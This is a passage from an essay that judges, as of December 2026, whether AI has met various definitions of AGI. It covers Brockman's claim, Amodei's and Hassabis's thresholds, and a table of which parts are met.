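Some people in the industry think AI has already passed the threshold. Greg Brockman of OpenAI ended his press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Constantin quotes him as saying that readers can decide whether the model qualifies, then adding "I think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a similar remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed AGI as not a very useful term, even though the company's mission is to build it.

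Brockman's claim depends on the definition of AGI. According to Constantin, OpenAI defines it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", but the company's Charter defines it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A model could be smarter than most people by many measures and still run an office worse than a good office manager would.

OpenAI also has less reason to avoid the claim than it once did. Declaring AGI had contractual consequences under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman told reporters that this was no longer so. Siegler argues that AGI has become a marketing term. Huang has a similar commercial reason for enthusiasm, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on.

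Siegler also complains that AGI is supposedly here, yet his computer still can't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. This is only moderate evidence, because an AI might fail at that for lack of access to airlines and taxis. Williams raises the deeper doubt that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over to much outside mathematics and coding, leaving us with AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* fit Williams's view better than Brockman's.

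Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same proof. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he points out that this includes making better AI. If he is right, the remaining gaps might close quickly. But his argument is a forecast, and it doesn't show that they have already closed.

Brockman's claim is strongest under the weaker definitions. DeepMind's "Competent AGI" requires only the ability of a median skilled adult at most mental tasks, and it allows for gaps. I think the leading models of December 2026 probably qualify. The case that they meet Legg's "minimal AGI" is weaker, because they still misread pictures that most people can understand.

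### The verdict in December 2026

On the public evidence, neither Amodei's event nor Hassabis's has happened. Amodei's is closer because Hassabis allows no weak spots. AI has met Amodei's standard in mathematics and has done extraordinary things in computer science, but he asks for "most relevant fields", and his other examples are biology, engineering and writing. Even on a generous judgment of those three, AI still lacks the world-beating skill with video and a screen that he requires. Nobody has written rules for Hassabis's Einstein test, so no AI can pass it yet.

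This verdict may understate what the laboratories' newest models can do. The models that solved Navier–Stokes and 3SUM were unreleased, and outsiders know them mainly through their best results. An unreleased model could be much better at reading pictures than any model tested in Google's exam.

In the table, "partly met" means an AI has met that part of the threshold in a narrow area or with substantial help from people. "Not met" includes parts with no good evidence either way.

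| Threshold | Part | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel-level AI (Amodei) | Mathematics | Met | AI solved Navier–Stokes and, with Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| | Computer science and programming | Partly met | AI beat experts on 3SUM, but is reliable only on software tasks lasting a few hours |
| | Biology | Partly met | AI found a new DNA system, but nobody knows what it does |
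| | Engineering and writing | Not met | No result compares with those in mathematics |
| | Video, mouse and keyboard at world-beating level | Not met | Leading models misread pictures that people find easy |
| | Hours to weeks of work alone | Partly met | One session may have lasted days, but reliability falls after a few hours |
| | Control of laboratory equipment | Partly met | Eve runs experiments, but on yeast |
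| | Millions of copies | Partly met | OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one problem |
| | 10 to 100 times human speed | Met | Agents wrote about 30 words a second |
| Human-level AI (Hassabis) | Every human mental ability | Not met | Visual perception is still weak |
| | Consistency | Not met | The best models averaged 86% on easy questions when they had to be right every time |
| | Invention on Einstein's or Picasso's level | Partly met | AI had new ideas within proofs, but people posed the great questions |
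| | Continual learning | Not met | Staff had to pass on insights and switch models |
| | Long-term planning | Partly met | Agents sustained a four-day effort, with people redirecting them |
| | Physical skill (in some of his statements) | Not met | Eve handles laboratory samples, which is far from an athlete's range of skills |
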